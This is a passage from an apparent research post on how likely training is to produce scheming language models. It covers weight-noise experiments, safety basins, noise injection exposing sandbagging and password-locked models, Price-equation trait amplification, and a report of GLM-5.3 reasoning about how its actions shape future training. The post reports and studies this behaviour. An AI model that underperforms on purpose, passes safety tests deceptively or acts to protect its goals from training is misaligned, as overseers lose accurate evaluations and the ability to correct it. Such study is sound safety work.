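| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |

Changing the outputs worked about as well as changing the weights, even though it used 1,000 candidates instead of 5,000. For this model, most of the improvement apparently comes from producing varied answers and voting over them. Selection mattered more for weaker models. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. But high scores after random changes are weak evidence that there are many models with different skills nearby, and even weaker evidence that there are models with different goals.

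This method could also miss schemers because random noise moves the weights equally in all directions, whereas training moves them in particular directions. With noise of 0.005 per weight, a typical sample from a model with 7 billion weights lands about 420 units from the starting point. Yet if a shift of just 0.05 in one specific direction would make the model a schemer, only about one sample in $10^{23}$ would move that far in that direction, although training might easily do so. Finding no schemers among thousands of random samples would therefore not show that training is unlikely to reach one.

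### Noise tests on safe and deceptive models

Other experiments have measured how well safety training survives random changes to the weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that chat models trained to refuse harmful requests stay about equally safe within a region around their weights and abruptly lose their safety outside it. The paper calls this region a safety basin and reports wider basins for larger models. In an example from *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), nine randomly changed copies of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model all refused to help hack a government database, though they worded their refusals differently.

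These basins are not yet evidence about the share of volume that schemers occupy. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) estimates their size by averaging a model's safety margin over 100 random directions. This average can help compare how robust models are, but a basin's volume depends on the distance to its edge in each direction, raised to the power of the number of weights. The tests also count refusals of harmful requests, which a schemer would give too if that helped it pass.

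Models that underperform on purpose are closer to schemers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) studied models told to do badly on a test and "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Adding random noise to the weights often raised their scores. When a model was told to do badly, a single random change usually produced a larger relative improvement than any change did for the same model under normal instructions. This happened in 61 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The password-locked models improved only when the password was missing.

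This suggests that the deliberate underperformance was more fragile than the abilities it concealed. If schemers were similarly fragile, each would have a relatively small local volume. EleutherAI's tests on *Poser* didn't support this, since noise in the weights changed misaligned models slightly less than aligned ones. Like *Poser*, the noise study used models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce deceptive models.

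### Which behaviors reinforcement learning amplifies

When training starts from a pretrained model, how often the model already shows a behavior may matter more than how much volume the behavior would have among random weights. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in small language models using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If a fraction $p$ of the model's outputs have a trait, and these outputs earn $d$ more reward on average than the others, the change in the trait's frequency is roughly proportional to

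$$p(1-p)\,d.$$

The experiments gave each possible output a fixed trait and varied how strongly the trait correlated with reward. Traits correlated with higher reward became more common, even though they didn't cause the reward. A trait that no output had at the start could not spread. The formula closely matched the changes during training.

For scheming, $d$ could be close to zero, because schemers and non-schemers may earn the same reward. Training would then leave their proportions roughly unchanged, much as equal losses do in the volume formula. If schemers did have a small advantage, it would take effect slowly at first, because $p(1-p)$ is about 250 times smaller at a frequency of 0.1 percent than at 50 percent. The analogy is loose, because the experiments tracked fixed traits of outputs, whereas a large model could develop new motives by combining abilities it already has.

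*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, develops a related way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo hopes such measurements can test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. Researchers might use the measurements to learn whether training favors the ingredients of scheming, without measuring volumes in a space of billions of weights.

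At least one ingredient of scheming has already appeared without anyone trying to elicit it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, during Apollo Research's standard tests, that its actions might become training data and make similar actions more likely in future models. The tests didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit grew out of reasoning about how to get reward during reinforcement learning.

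A schemer that wants to protect its goals from training needs this kind of reasoning, which may require little extra from a model that already reasons this way. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. The transcripts are evidence about one model's behavior, and they don't measure how much volume schemers occupy or how likely training is to produce a schemer.
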